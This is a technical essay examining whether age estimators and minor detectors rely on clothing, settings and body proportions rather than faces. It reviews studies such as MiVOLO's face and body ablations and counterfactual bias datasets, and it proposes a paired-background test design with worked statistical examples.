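Plain averaging cut the error from 7.22 years to 4.77. If all of the error were personal, it would have fallen to about 2.3. Putting 7.22 and 4.77 into the formula gives a shared error of roughly 4.4 years, which adding more annotators would not remove. This is a rough estimate because it treats average errors as typical ones and assumes ten guesses for each control picture.

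The 43 annotators who saw a control photograph of the actress Marcia Cross at 53 misjudged her age by 16 years on average. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh attribute this to her youthful appearance. Much of the error that annotators share in LAGENDA may likewise come from a real gap between how old people look and how old they are. Some of it could come from clothing or surroundings, but the published figures don't separate the two causes.

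The team reduced the error further, to 3.47 years, by giving more weight to annotators who had done well on the control pictures. That figure may be too low. Under the published formula, the best annotator's guess carries less than 10% more weight than an average annotator's, which seems too little to explain such an improvement. The team also apparently used the same control pictures to set the weights and test the result.

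### Two annotators who agree

Two members of Kireev's team labelled the 10,000 pictures in the Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset by apparent age. Under the team's rules, drawings, statues and cartoons of children counted, as did blurred pictures and partly visible bodies if the annotator could identify a child.

The annotators had no rule against using clothes or surroundings to judge age. The rule on blurred pictures may even have encouraged them to use both, since a blurred figure with no visible face offers few other clues to age.

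The two annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each labelled 17% of the pictures "Child" at random would agree on about 72% of them. The two annotators disagreed on only 63 pictures, an agreement of 99.4%, which gives a kappa of 0.98. But those 63 disagreements remained after discussion. The annotators had first labelled 1,000 pictures separately and discussed the ones on which they differed, then done the same with the rest. The kappa therefore probably describes their agreement after discussion, and their independent judgements must have differed more often. Some of those differences were oversights, such as missing a child in the background, and discussing them improved the labels.

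Kireev and colleagues conclude that the task is well defined and depends only weakly on the annotator's personal opinion. That is a reasonable claim about reliability, meaning whether different people give the same answer, but it doesn't establish validity, meaning whether the answer is right. Two people with similar habits can make the same mistake, which is counted as agreement when kappa is calculated.

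An invented example shows how this could distort a test. One hundred adults aged 18 to 20 are each photographed at a playground. Judging by the person alone, both annotators would label the same 20 of them "Child". With the playground in view, they both label those 20 and the same 15 others, so they still agree on every picture. A detector that has learned to react to playgrounds in the same way flags all 35, while a detector that ignores the playground flags only the 20.

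| Detector | Pictures flagged | True positive rate against the labels | Adults wrongly flagged, by actual age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the playground | 35 | 100% | 35 |
| Ignores the playground | 20 | 57% | 20 |

Measured against the labels, the detector with the shortcut is perfect and the better one misses 15 "children".

Nobody has shown that this happened in either dataset. Most children in everyday photographs are obviously children, and a playground is unlikely to change how anyone labels a toddler or a 50-year-old man. Any effect is probably concentrated among teenagers, young adults and people whose faces are hard to see.

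Such labels are arguably still correct as labels of apparent age, which Kireev and colleagues chose partly because many jurisdictions use it in their legal definitions. If someone looks 17 at a playground, 17 is arguably her apparent age. But if she looks 19 in front of a plain wall on the same day, the label depends partly on the setting, and a detector trained to match it estimates age partly from the setting too.

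Researchers could measure this directly by placing the same people, whose ages are known, against different backgrounds and showing each annotator one randomly chosen version of each person. The difference between backgrounds in how often annotators chose "Child" would be the human counterpart of a detector's context effect. Because the ages are known, researchers could also tell whether a background made the labels more or less accurate.

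## Tests that hide the face or isolate the body

Researchers can test which parts of a picture an age estimator uses by removing one part and measuring how much worse the estimates become. If hiding the face makes little difference, the model can estimate age from the rest of the picture. If the estimates become useless, either the rest of the picture contains little information about age or the model can't use it. Researchers have run such tests mainly on age estimators.

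LAGENDA, the collection of everyday photographs with ten age guesses per person, covers ages 0 to 95 almost evenly. If the spread were perfectly even, a model that ignored the pictures and always answered 47.5 would be off by about 24 years on average. An error well below that means the model is getting age information from the part of the image that was left visible.

### Two crops, one estimate

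The main experiment is from 2023 and uses MiVOLO, an age estimator that Kuprashevich and Tolstykh published that year. Newer models now outperform it, but it suits this kind of test because the same network accepts a face, a body or both.

A detector finds the faces and people in a photograph, and a matching step pairs each face with a body. The software scales both crops to 224 by 224 pixels, padding them to keep their proportions, and divides each into 784 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, called features.

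It then combines the two crops by cross-attention, which updates the features of each crop using the other. For the face, the calculation is roughly:

updated face features = softmax(face queries × body keys / √d) × body values

Each face patch supplies a query, and each body patch supplies a key and a value. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how relevant that body patch is to that face patch. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps them in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to 1. The face patch then receives a weighted average of the body values. Nowak, whose farm pipeline uses the second version of MiVOLO, lists posture, clothing and scale among the cues that can affect the face features this way.

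Kuprashevich and Tolstykh randomly blanked the body crop in a tenth of the training examples. They blanked the face crop in half of the examples that had a usable body crop, because the network might otherwise have relied on the face and learned little about bodies. Blanking the face helps when a face is out of view, but it also teaches the network to use clothes wherever clothes predict age.

Body crops are rectangles and often include parts of other people. The software erases any detected object that overlaps the rectangle, along with the person's own face, then trims the result and discards it if too little remains. But the software detects only faces and people, so a toy or climbing frame inside the rectangle stays in the picture. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh suggest that accurate outlines of the body would improve the method.

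### How much the body crop contributes

The table gives the mean absolute error, in years, of the version trained on about 500,000 pictures similar to those in LAGENDA.

| Test pictures | Face only | Body only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAGENDA | 4.09 | 7.41 | 3.99 |
| IMDB-clean (celebrities) | 4.15 | 6.66 | 4.09 |
| UTKFace (ages 21 to 60) | 3.86 | 4.62 | 3.70 |

On LAGENDA, the body-only error is less than a third of the error from guessing the same age for everyone, so the body crop contains a lot of age information. About half of the body-only estimates were within five years of the label, compared with 70% of the face-only estimates. The body-only figure is probably slightly too high, because the team excluded pictures with unusable body crops, keeping 89% of the collection.

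Clothing may have influenced LAGENDA's labels, but the celebrity pictures are labeled with actual ages. The body-only error on those pictures was 6.66 years, so the model was not merely reproducing the annotators' habits.

Adding the body to a visible face reduced the average error on LAGENDA by only 0.10 years. Individual estimates can change much more than the average error, so this result doesn't show that MiVOLO hardly uses the body when it has a face. Suppose two people are both 19 and the model estimates their ages as 20 and 16 from their faces. With the bodies included, both estimates become 17. The average error is 2 years in each case, but a detector with a threshold of 18 now wrongly flags both people instead of one.

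### From celebrities to everyday pictures

A model that has learned how one group of people dresses should do worse on pictures of other people. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh trained a second MiVOLO only on celebrity pictures and tested it on all three collections.

| Test pictures | Face only | Body only |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB-clean (celebrities) | 4.35 | 6.87 |
| LAGENDA | 5.40 | 10.52 |
| UTKFace (ages 21 to 60) | 5.12 | 6.36 |

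Between the celebrity pictures and LAGENDA, the face error rose by 24% and the body error by 53% (percentages calculated here from the errors Kuprashevich and Tolstykh published). One would expect the body error to rise more if the model had learned to judge age from evening gowns and dinner jackets.

But the collections also differ in the ages they cover. Lehmann, Pacut and Paziewski, in *Face and silhouette based age estimation for child detection system*, counted 177,235 adults and 14 children under three in the IMDB pictures they used. A model trained on pictures like these would estimate toddlers' ages poorly whatever they wore. On UTKFace, the body error was 7% lower than on the celebrity pictures and the face error was 18% higher, which shows how much the age range matters.

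A fairer comparison uses the same test pictures and changes only the training data. On LAGENDA, the model trained on celebrities had a face error 32% higher than the model trained on matching pictures, and a body error 42% higher. On UTKFace, the figures were 33% and 38%. Learning from bodies still seems to transfer slightly worse than learning from faces, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 24% and 53%. The celebrity training set was also less than half the size of the other and had a different mix of ages, so this comparison is weak evidence that the model relied on clothes.

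### Later models

In *Beyond Specialization*, Kuprashevich, Alekseenko and Tolstykh (2024) trained a second version of MiVOLO that takes larger crops. They used about 40% more data and blurred up to 70% of the faces in the later stage of training. On LAGENDA, the body-only error fell from 7.41 to 6.16 years, and the error with both face and body crops fell from 3.99 to 3.65 years. The blurring may explain why the relative improvement was about twice as large for the body-only estimates, but the team changed several things at once.

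They also hid the face from general vision-language models, using 3,062 people from LAGENDA aged up to 90. The results for five of the eight models were:

| Model | Error with face, years | Error without face, years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.07 | 5.73 |
| MiVOLO, second version | 4.33 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4V | 4.66 | 7.82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 6.20 | 9.58 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 7.59 | 18.44 |

GPT-4o did better without the face than LLaVA-NeXT did with it. LLaVA 1.5's error was close to the 22.5 years that guessing the same age every time would give for this sample. GPT-4o's result on the same people shows that the pictures contained age information, so LLaVA 1.5 may have done badly because pictures of people with missing faces are unusual. MiVOLO was trained on many such pictures. The comparison also slightly favours OpenAI's models, because the team removed the pictures that those models refused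 to answer about, more than a fifth of the original sample.

How much the body helps with age estimation also depends on the test pictures. When Kuprashevich and colleagues fine-tuned another vision-language model, ShareGPT4V, its lowest error on LAGENDA was 3.87 years with whole-person crops and 4.32 years with face crops. On Adience, a collection of face pictures, the version trained on faces did better, choosing the right age group 67.95% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the version trained on whole people.

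*Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 models on eight collections. MiVOLO came third, with an average error of 5.10 years, compared with 6.91 for the next-best specialised model. Ren and colleagues attribute this lead partly to clothing and posture, but they never tested MiVOLO without the body. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh's own results make that explanation doubtful. They trained a face-only network of nearly the same design on the same pictures, and MiVOLO with face and body crops beat it by only 0.01 to 0.12 years, depending on the collection. That gain can't account for much of a 1.81-year lead. The network's design and training data, which Ren and colleagues also mention, are more likely reasons.

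The body was much less useful in the field. On the farm cameras in Zimbabwe, Nowak's age model returned the same default of 22.4 years in 89% of the cases where it had a body and no face. Nowak excluded these estimates because the system would have treated toddlers as adults. Image quality may explain the result, since many of the figures were small and badly lit. The pipeline also includes a version of MiVOLO that Nowak had fine-tuned on face collections, which could have weakened its ability to use bodies. Both explanations are simpler than a third possibility, that the farm lacked the clothes and settings that predict age in web photographs.

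### Hidden faces in video

*P-Age* (Ali, Marisetty and Bremond) tests a system that sorts short videos into four groups: baby or child, teenager, adult and elderly. One part processes the video frames and another processes a crop of the face. Together, the two parts classified 89.55% of the test videos correctly.

For the tests with hidden faces, the researchers used only the part of the system that processes the frames. It scored 87.56% with faces visible, 77.61% with faces blurred and 76.88% with faces blacked out. Hiding the face lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, but it stayed far above the roughly 32% that always choosing the largest group would achieve. Most of the mistakes in difficult cases were between teenagers and adults, the groups that a system for detecting minors has to tell apart.

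In a separate comparison, the frames with blurred faces gave better results (77.25%) than the best face-only classifier (70.37%), the opposite of what happened with MiVOLO. Ali and colleagues credit the body and its movement. However, their videos are stock footage found by searching for words such as "toddler" and "teen". They used the search words as labels, which three experts then checked. Stock footage of toddlers probably shows more nurseries and toys than footage of adults. The researchers describe no step that isolates the person from the background in the training videos, so the system could have learned those settings too.

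### Silhouettes

A silhouette is an outline filled with a single colour. It would remove the face, fabric and background, leaving the shape of the clothed body. Lehmann and colleagues, who worked with Dyżurnet.pl, a Polish hotline for reports of illegal online content, instead use "silhouettes" to mean ordinary colour crops of clothed people.

They trained one model on faces and another on these crops, and sorted the results into four age groups. If "18 or over" counts as a decision that someone is an adult, the results are:

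| Actual group | Face model chose "18 or over" | Person-crop model chose "18 or over" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Under 1% | 3% |
| 3–12 | 1% | 11% |
| 13–17 | 15% | 26% |
| 18 or over | 85% | 88% |

If used to detect minors, the two models would wrongly flag 15% and 12% of adults. The person-crop model would miss more minors in every group, including about a quarter of teenagers. The two models were tested on different pictures, so small differences between their results mean little.

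The study is weak evidence about body cues because the model could have used the face. The team kept only crops in which software detected exactly one face, and they describe no step that hides it. Where pictures had no age label, the team added one using a face-based age estimator. For those pictures, the new model was trained to reproduce estimates based on the face, and using the face may have been the easiest way to do that.

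Research on gait, the way a person walks, uses real silhouettes. A common method averages the outlines from one walking cycle into a single image. In *Ordinal Distribution Regression for Gait-based Age Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) propose using gait to estimate the age of people who are too far away for a face image or whose faces are covered. Their method breaks age estimation into a series of yes-or-no questions. If each question is whether the person is older than a given age, the one for 17 in effect detects minors.

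Many studies have estimated age from the way people walk. *Data-Driven Meta-Analysis and Public-Dataset Evaluation for Sensor-Based Gait Age Estimation* (2025) pools 59 of them, with more than 75,000 people in total, though some used radar or wearable sensors instead of video. It treats an error below three years in real-world conditions as a goal.

Gait images come closer than MiVOLO's crops to isolating the body because they exclude T-shirt prints, playgrounds and most toys, but they still include the outline of a skirt, a thick coat or a school bag. They also mix shape with movement. *From Face to Gait* (2021) notes that it was unclear whether an earlier system, which predicted gender from a single silhouette, used the person's outline or their walk. The same doubt applies to age, and a detector that works on single photographs cannot analyse a walk.

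### Head height and body height

The ratio of head height to body height is a more specific measurement. A newborn's head is about a quarter of the body's length, and an adult's is between a seventh and an eighth. Lehmann and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Ince and others that uses this ratio to tell children from adults, but they do not report its accuracy.

Software has to locate the head and body before it can calculate the ratio, and it can do this less accurately for children. *Synthetic-Child* (2026) found that a standard model for locating points on the body systematically misplaced children's heads and shoulders, and attributed this to the model having learned adult proportions. According to *Generative Proxemics* (2023), the widely used three-dimensional body model SMPL also covers only adult shapes, so most software that estimates body shape doesn't explicitly allow for children.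 About 10% of the images in the collection studied there included children, and the researchers had to add a parameter for them.

Assumptions based on adult bodies cause even more trouble when part of the body is out of view. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) estimates a person's full height in the picture from the distances between visible points, such as the two wrists. It assumes standard proportions and a standard height of 1.7 metres. This worked well for sorting people by their size in the image, but it would be misleading for judging age. If software estimated height as 7.5 times the height of the head, a child 1.2 metres tall with a 20-centimetre head would come out at 1.5 metres. A head that is large relative to the body is a sign of youth, but here it makes the estimate taller.

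### Short adults and tall teenagers

Body size is a weak cue even when software can measure it. The measurements below are invented but realistic. One detector flags anyone shorter than 1.5 metres, and the other flags anyone whose head is more than 15% of their height.

| Person | Height | Head | Head as share of height | Flagged by height | Flagged by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 7 | 1.20 m | 20 cm | 16.7% | Yes | Yes |
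| Tall 15-year-old | 1.85 m | 23.5 cm | 12.7% | No | No |
| Adult of average height | 1.75 m | 23 cm | 13.1% | No | No |
| Short adult | 1.48 m | 21.5 cm | 14.5% | Yes | No |
| Adult with achondroplasia | 1.30 m | 24 cm | 18.5% | Yes | Yes |

The ratio corrects the mistake about the short adult, but not the one about the adult with achondroplasia. Achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, shortens the limbs much more than the head or trunk, so both height and the ratio suggest a child. Only the face and other signs of maturity could correct the error. For the tall 15-year-old, both measurements wrongly suggest an adult. Many girls are also close to their adult height by 14 or 15, so height is a poor guide to whether they are under 18.

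Clothing can affect the ratio too. If the adult of average height wore a hat that added five centimetres and the software counted it as part of his head, the ratio would rise to 15.6% and the second detector would flag him.

Ren and colleagues, Nowak, and the studies of MiVOLO, the Polish person crops and the videos report no separate error rates for short adults, people with dwarfism or tall adolescents. Even a very high error rate for people with dwarfism would barely change their overall averages, because people with dwarfism are a tiny share of any general collection.

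Size is more useful when another person provides the scale. Nowak identified carried infants by looking for a small detection box with an infant's proportions inside a larger person's box. This rule produced 56 detections in the pilot, in an age group for which the face and body estimates were useless, but Nowak doesn't report how many were correct.

### Physique and dress in the same crop

MiVOLO's error of 7.41 years shows that a picture without a face still contains information about age. It doesn't show whether that information comes from maturity cues, such as leg length and shoulder width, or from clothes, hair, posture and background. The blank area where the face was also provides a clue, because its size relative to the body indicates how large the head is.

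Hair can mislead a model of this kind. Kuprashevich and colleagues examined ChatGPT's gender errors and found that it sometimes misclassified men with long hair. They did not examine its age errors in the same way.

Two models that rely on different cues could get the same score in a test that only hides the face. Suppose one estimates age from the limbs and shoulders, and the other from the style of the clothes. If nearly everyone in the test pictures dresses typically for their age, both could be off by 7.41 years on average. But if a woman of 25 wore a school blazer, the first model would still classify her as an adult, while the second might classify her as a schoolgirl.

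## Experiments that change the context and keep the person the same

A researcher could tell these two models apart by showing each one two pictures of the 25-year-old woman, one in a school blazer and one in a plain jacket. Her face, limbs and shoulders are the same in both, so even an unusually young face couldn't explain a difference between them. If a model's age estimate is six years lower in the blazer picture, the blazer caused the drop. Comparing a detector's flags in the same way for many people measures the context effect.

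Comparing ordinary photographs doesn't isolate the effect of context. Suppose a detector wrongly flags more adults at playgrounds than in offices. The swings may be responsible, but adults at playgrounds may also be younger on average, dress more casually and look at the camera less often. Matching the two groups on age and sex would remove only some of these differences. *Darks and Stripes* (2020), a study of whether clothing changes how heavy people look, first compared matched photographs of different people, but these still differed in background, face shape, pose, camera angle and the fit of the clothes. The study then edited the colour and pattern of the clothing in existing photographs and left the rest of each picture unchanged.

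### No direct test on a minor detector

We found no study of a minor detector that changed the context and kept the person the same, and no study of an age estimator that changed the uniform, the toys or the playground around the same person. The collection that Kireev and colleagues labelled shows children in many contexts, but its pictures come from the web, so the person changes along with the context.

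The closest published test covers only a few portraits. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets a user alter a portrait and see how a model's output changes. An image generator rebuilds the portrait from up to 18 layers of settings, which the user can mix with settings from other portraits. When the researchers tried this on an age estimator, changes in clothing colour and lighting noticeably affected its estimates.

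That result is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of examples and gives no error rate. The edits may also have changed more than the researchers intended. Kirchler and colleagues themselves show that an automatic edit meant to add make-up also altered the shape of the face. If an edit that darkened a shirt also made the face look slightly older, the estimator may have been right to raise its estimate.

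Other tests have kept the person the same and changed the appearance of the face, as NIST did with glasses. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos reported in July 2026 that superficial changes to a face can reverse an age decision (*Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*). Neither test changed the person's surroundings.

Researchers have gone much further with other judgements, especially those that vision-language models make about adults' pay, education and character.

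### One person in many places

*Cultural Counterfactuals* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) placed the same person in different settings and asked vision-language models about that person. The researchers generated 7,200 pictures of adults, covering six racial groups, two genders and three age groups (young, middle-aged and old). The settings were real photographs of places of worship, of eight countries, and of homes and streets at three income levels. The researchers then gave an image-editing model a person and a place side by side and instructed it to put the person in the scene.

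The editor sometimes left out the person or hid the setting, so the researchers filtered the results automatically. One check compared each edited image with the two originals. In another, they removed the person and had a model identify the setting from what remained. They regenerated the images that failed, for up to five rounds in all, and ended with 59,827 images in 10,331 sets. Each set shows one person in every setting of its type.

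Eight models then produced more than nine million responses. In one task, the model had to set the pay for the person pictured, newly hired for a technology job in San Francisco. The researchers subtracted the average answer for the same person across all eight countries from each answer. A model unaffected by the background would score about zero for every country. The table gives the average for the five models that could name the country in at least 67% of the pictures.

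| Country in the background | Average change in salary | Models below their own average |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | +$1,738 | 0 of 5 |
| China | +$1,400 | 1 of 5 |
| United States | +$1,393 | 1 of 5 |
| France | +$1,101 | 1 of 5 |
| South Africa | −$554 | 5 of 5 |
| Morocco | −$785 | 4 of 5 |
| India | −$1,174 | 4 of 5 |
| Brazil | −$3,118 | 5 of 5 |

In one of the five, Qwen2.5-VL, moving a person from Brazil to Germany raised the salary by about $10,400.

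The other three models gave inconsistent results and were poor at recognising the countries. LLaVA-v1.6 named the right country in 23% of pictures, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Similarly, a minor detector that can't recognise a playground will show no playground effect, however badly it judges age from faces. Howard and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness". A vision-language model that shows no context effect should therefore also have to name the setting.

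Random variation can also make a model look more sensitive to the setting than it is. When the researchers asked for keywords describing the person, Gemma-3-12b gave almost entirely different words in each setting. But its words also changed almost completely when they gave it the same picture again, so much of the difference between settings may have been noise.

The salary results show that a setting can affect a model's answer about a person even when the question is about the person alone. They don't show how large the effect would be for age, since all the people in the pictures were adults and none of the questions asked how old they were. The background should affect age estimates less, because a clear face contains information about age. Nothing in a face reveals what someone should earn, so a model asked about salary has little to use except stereotypes.

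### One scene with many faces

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, did the reverse, keeping the scene and changing the face. Their dataset, FOCUS, starts from 48 real photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. An image editor made ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial categories and two genders, for 480 pictures in total. Clothes, pose, lighting and background were meant to stay the same.

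The team tested five vision-language models. In one task, a model chose between two versions of the same photograph. The team showed each pair twice, in opposite orders, and kept the result only if the model chose the same picture both times. The models tended to choose the male version when asked who earned more, and the female version when asked whom they would rather approach for directions. In another task, a model recommended a salary from a portrait and a short biography. Changing only the face could change the salary. This effect was strongest for chief executives, although its size and direction varied between models and occupations.

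The most useful result for minor detection comes from comparing FOCUS with VisBias, an earlier collection of real photographs in which the context varies as well as the face. Chen and colleagues measured how far Gemini's answers about each racial group differed from its answers overall. For salary, the difference for Black people was 19.4 in VisBias and 3.9 in FOCUS, and the other four groups also had smaller differences in FOCUS. Some of Gemini's apparent response to race in VisBias may therefore have been a response to clothes or setting. For education, however, the difference for Black people was larger in FOCUS, at 4.9 against 2.5.

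A version of this design that varies the person's age would measure how strongly a detector responds to the face. Researchers could place adults aged 20, 25, 30 and 40 in the same playground. If moving a 25-year-old from an office to the playground raised the flag rate as much as replacing her with a 21-year-old in the office, the playground would have the same effect as lowering her apparent age by about four years. This measure is easier to interpret than a flag rate alone, which depends on where the developer set the threshold.

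### One irrelevant attribute

Zhao and Yamasaki (2025), in *Exploring Fairness across Fine-Grained Attributes in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested a much wider range of cues. They had GPT-4o read the captions of everyday photographs and suggest attributes that might bias a model, which produced 12,848 candidates. They filtered these for social importance and then selected 378 by hand, including attire colour, building material and weather.

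For each attribute, GPT-4o wrote five questions that the attribute should not affect, along with pairs of image descriptions that differed only in the attribute. An image generator turned the descriptions into pictures, giving 1,890 tasks and 3,780 images. One pair showed a modern and a classic living room, and the question was how environmentally conscious the residents were. The researchers then checked whether a model answered consistently across the two kinds of picture.

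| Attribute that changed | o1 | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic, such as gender | 65.9% | 51.2% | 52.8% |
| Cultural | 54.5% | 39.6% | 51.8% |
| Place and environment | 48.3% | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| Behaviour | 56.9% | 47.1% | 48.0% |
| Style and objects | 49.3% | 42.4% | 48.4% |

All five models in the study, including the three shown here, were most consistent when a demographic attribute changed. Zhao and Yamasaki conclude that cultural, environmental and behavioural cues affect the models more than demographic ones do.

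The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence from the other two datasets. The generator made both pictures from scratch, so other things could have changed along with the attribute. Changing the place also alters more of the picture than changing the gender does. The paper doesn't report a consistency rate for two sets of pictures made from the same description, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency would have occurred even if the description had stayed the same.

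Generating each picture from scratch would be a serious flaw in a test of age detection. A generator asked for "a person at a playground" may well draw someone younger than when asked for "a person in an office". A detector that flagged more of the playground pictures could then be responding correctly to younger faces rather than to the setting.

### Cases where the background hardly mattered

Models do not always rely on context. In *Background Hardly Matters*, Ras, Dotsch and colleagues (2019) studied networks that predict what personality people will attribute to someone in a video or picture. They corrected two faults in earlier work: overlapping training and test data, and supposed backgrounds that still contained parts of the face. They then found no evidence that the background improved predictions, and adding it made every model worse.

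An animal detector gave a similar result. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) placed seals from 44 photographs into 15 new environments each, producing 660 pictures. The detector missed the seal in only 42 of them (6.4%). It missed almost none of the seals in offices and cities. The miss rate was highest on beaches, at 31.8%, because sand sometimes obscured the animal's features.

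A background can affect a detector without serving as a cue. A cluttered playground might make a child's face harder to find, which would lower the flag rate and hide some of the effect of the swings. The seal detector also labelled some clouds and studio equipment as seals. Similarly, a minor detector might mistake a doll for a child, and the doll would then trigger the flag, not the adult standing nearby.

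### A design for minor detectors

A full test needs both adults and minors, each shown in a child-typical setting and a neutral one. Images of adults show how the setting affects false alarms, and images of minors show how it affects misses. Both groups should include many people within a few years of 18, for whom context is most likely to change the decision, as well as people whose faces make it clear whether they are adults or minors.

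The settings might be 20 playgrounds and 20 offices, all photographed without people, because a real child in the background would make "child" the correct answer. *ContextShift* (2026), a test of object detectors, takes a similar precaution by using only backgrounds in which software finds no objects. The experiment also needs many playgrounds, since testing 200 adults in front of the same slide would show little about playgrounds in general.

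Researchers may also want to know how much the worst playground background impairs detection. If they use the same pictures to choose that background and to measure its effect, chance will exaggerate the result. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) avoids this by choosing the hardest combination of objects and backgrounds with one group of classifiers and one set of images, then measuring its effect with different classifiers and images.

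Software should cut out each person and paste them at the same size and position in both settings. Copying the pixels is safer than having a generative editor redraw the person, because even a small change to the skin or jaw could alter apparent age. Clothing and toys need separate tests. The same adult could wear a school blazer in one image and an ordinary jacket of the same colour in the other, or hold a teddy bear and then a handbag of about the same size. If researchers changed the blazer, the toy and the playground together, they couldn't tell which change affected the result.

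These experiments should fix the detector's threshold in advance and record its scores as well as its flags. If a playground raises an adult's score from 0.1 to 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the flags alone won't show the effect.

Several checks are needed before anyone can attribute a difference to the setting.

| Check | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare the pixels of the face in the two versions | The editor altered the face |
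| Have people judge the person's age with the surroundings hidden | The editing changed apparent age |
| Paste the person back into the original photograph | Cutting and pasting affects the detector |
| Move the person from one office to another | Any new background affects the detector |
| Run the detector on the empty playground | The detector flags the scene or an object in it |

The first check can follow Chen and colleagues, who used software to locate the face and measured how much the pixels had changed inside and outside it. The average change was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside. A test of context should instead show more change outside the face than inside it, and ideally no change to the face.

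The second check is essential for age, and the existing datasets don't provide it. Three members of Howard's team each inspected 100 pictures and found none in which the person's age group was wrong. But they would not have noticed a face that went from 19 to 16, because their only options were "young", "middle-aged" and "old". Chen's team told its editor to preserve approximate age, yet lists perceived age among the things that may have changed. For minor detection, raters should see the person against plain grey, because a visible playground could influence them too. Each rater should also see only one version of each person, so that memory of one version doesn't affect the judgement of another.

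The move between offices shows how much the model's output varies for no good reason. When Chen and colleagues mirrored their pictures left to right, the model chose the same salary band only 82% of the time. An equally unstable detector would change many of its decisions in any new setting.

A face-based age estimator is a useful comparison because its tight crop contains almost nothing of the playground. Its output should barely change, and if it changes more than that, the editing has probably altered the face.

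### A worked example

Suppose researchers run the adult half of this test with 200 people. The detector wrongly flags 8 of them in the office and 26 in the playground. It flags 6 people in both places, 20 only in the playground, 2 only in the office, and 172 in neither.

| | Flagged in playground | Not flagged in playground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in office | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Not flagged in office | 20 | 172 | 192 |
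| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The false positive rate is 4% in the office and 13% in the playground:

context effect = 26/200 − 8/200 = 9 percentage points

All the evidence for the effect comes from the 22 people for whom the decision changed. The 6 people flagged in both places, who perhaps look young, and the 172 flagged in neither don't contribute to it.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, asks whether chance could explain how those 22 divide. If the setting made no difference, about 11 should fall on each side. The test statistic is

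(20 − 2)² / (20 + 2) = 324 / 22 ≈ 14.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of at least 14.7 about one time in 8,000. The setting almost certainly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 13.4 percentage points.

The interpretation of the nine-point effect then depends on the checks. Suppose moving the same adults between two offices changes 9 decisions, with 5 people flagged only in the first office and 4 only in the second. The effect is half a percentage point, and McNemar's statistic is 0.11. The detector is somewhat unstable, but the changes go about equally in both directions, so this instability can't account for a split of 20 to 2.

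An average effect of nine percentage points can also hide a much larger effect on some people. Suppose 60 of the adults are aged 18 to 22, and this group includes 18 of the 20 people flagged only in the playground and 1 of the 2 flagged only in the office. The context effect is then 28 points for this group and less than 1 point for the other 140 adults. Researchers who recruited mostly middle-aged adults would conclude that the same detector hardly uses context.

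When the people pictured are minors, any additional flags are correct. If the detector flags 168 of 200 minors in the office and 182 in the playground, the context effect is 7 percentage points. But the detector misses 32 minors in the office and only 18 in the playground, even though their faces are the same. Someone who tested it only on playground pictures would overestimate how well it recognises minors elsewhere.

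Even a large effect wouldn't show which feature of the setting caused it. The detector might be reacting to the swings, the bright plastic or the outdoor light. Researchers could narrow this down by removing the swings from the playground or by adding a park without play equipment as another setting.

### Whether the editing causes the effect

A detector may respond to traces of editing, such as a hard edge around the hair or light from the wrong side, rather than to the context. Pasting the person into both settings helps only if the traces are equally strong in both.

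*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* includes a "check image", which puts the object back into its original surroundings using the same processing as the background swaps. If the classifier's output changes on the check image, the processing is responsible. *Noise or Signal* (2020), an earlier study of backgrounds in object recognition, gives each object a new background from a picture of the same class. For minor detection, this would mean replacing the playground behind a person with a different playground.

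Howard and colleagues regenerated 180 sets of each type twice, using new random starting points for the editor. Qwen2.5-VL's salary gap between the richer and poorer countries hardly changed. Accidental flaws in individual pictures are therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the editor could still be changing people's appearance in a consistent way. If it always brightens and smooths skin in sunny scenes, it will do so from every starting point. This might not matter for salary estimates, but smooth skin is a maturity cue, and a detector would be right to respond to it. Repeating the experiment with a second editor is a better test. Chen's team did this for its multiple-choice questions and found broadly the same pattern.

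The most convincing way to address concerns about editing is to use unedited photographs. Adult volunteers could visit an office and a playground on the same day, in the same clothes, and pose for the same camera. Light and expression would vary more than in edited pictures, so the study would need more people or several photographs of each person. If both methods gave an effect of about nine points, editing would be unlikely to explain it.

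### Unnatural combinations

The test images may also be unlike any the detector will process in use. A picture of a man in a dinner jacket at the top of a slide is unusual, and a detector might misclassify him for that reason rather than because it associates slides with children.

A shortcut causes visible errors only when the cue suggests the wrong age group, so a test has to include pictures where it does. These pictures can still be realistic. Parents, teachers and maintenance workers spend time at playgrounds, and casual clothes suit both a playground and many offices. For minors, a shop or a living room would be a more natural neutral setting than an office.

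Researchers can also measure how unusual each combination of person and setting is. *ContextShift* scores how well an object fits a scene by how often the two occur together relative to chance. With a similar score, researchers could report the context effect separately for plausible and implausible pictures. An effect that appeared only in implausible pictures would matter less in practice.

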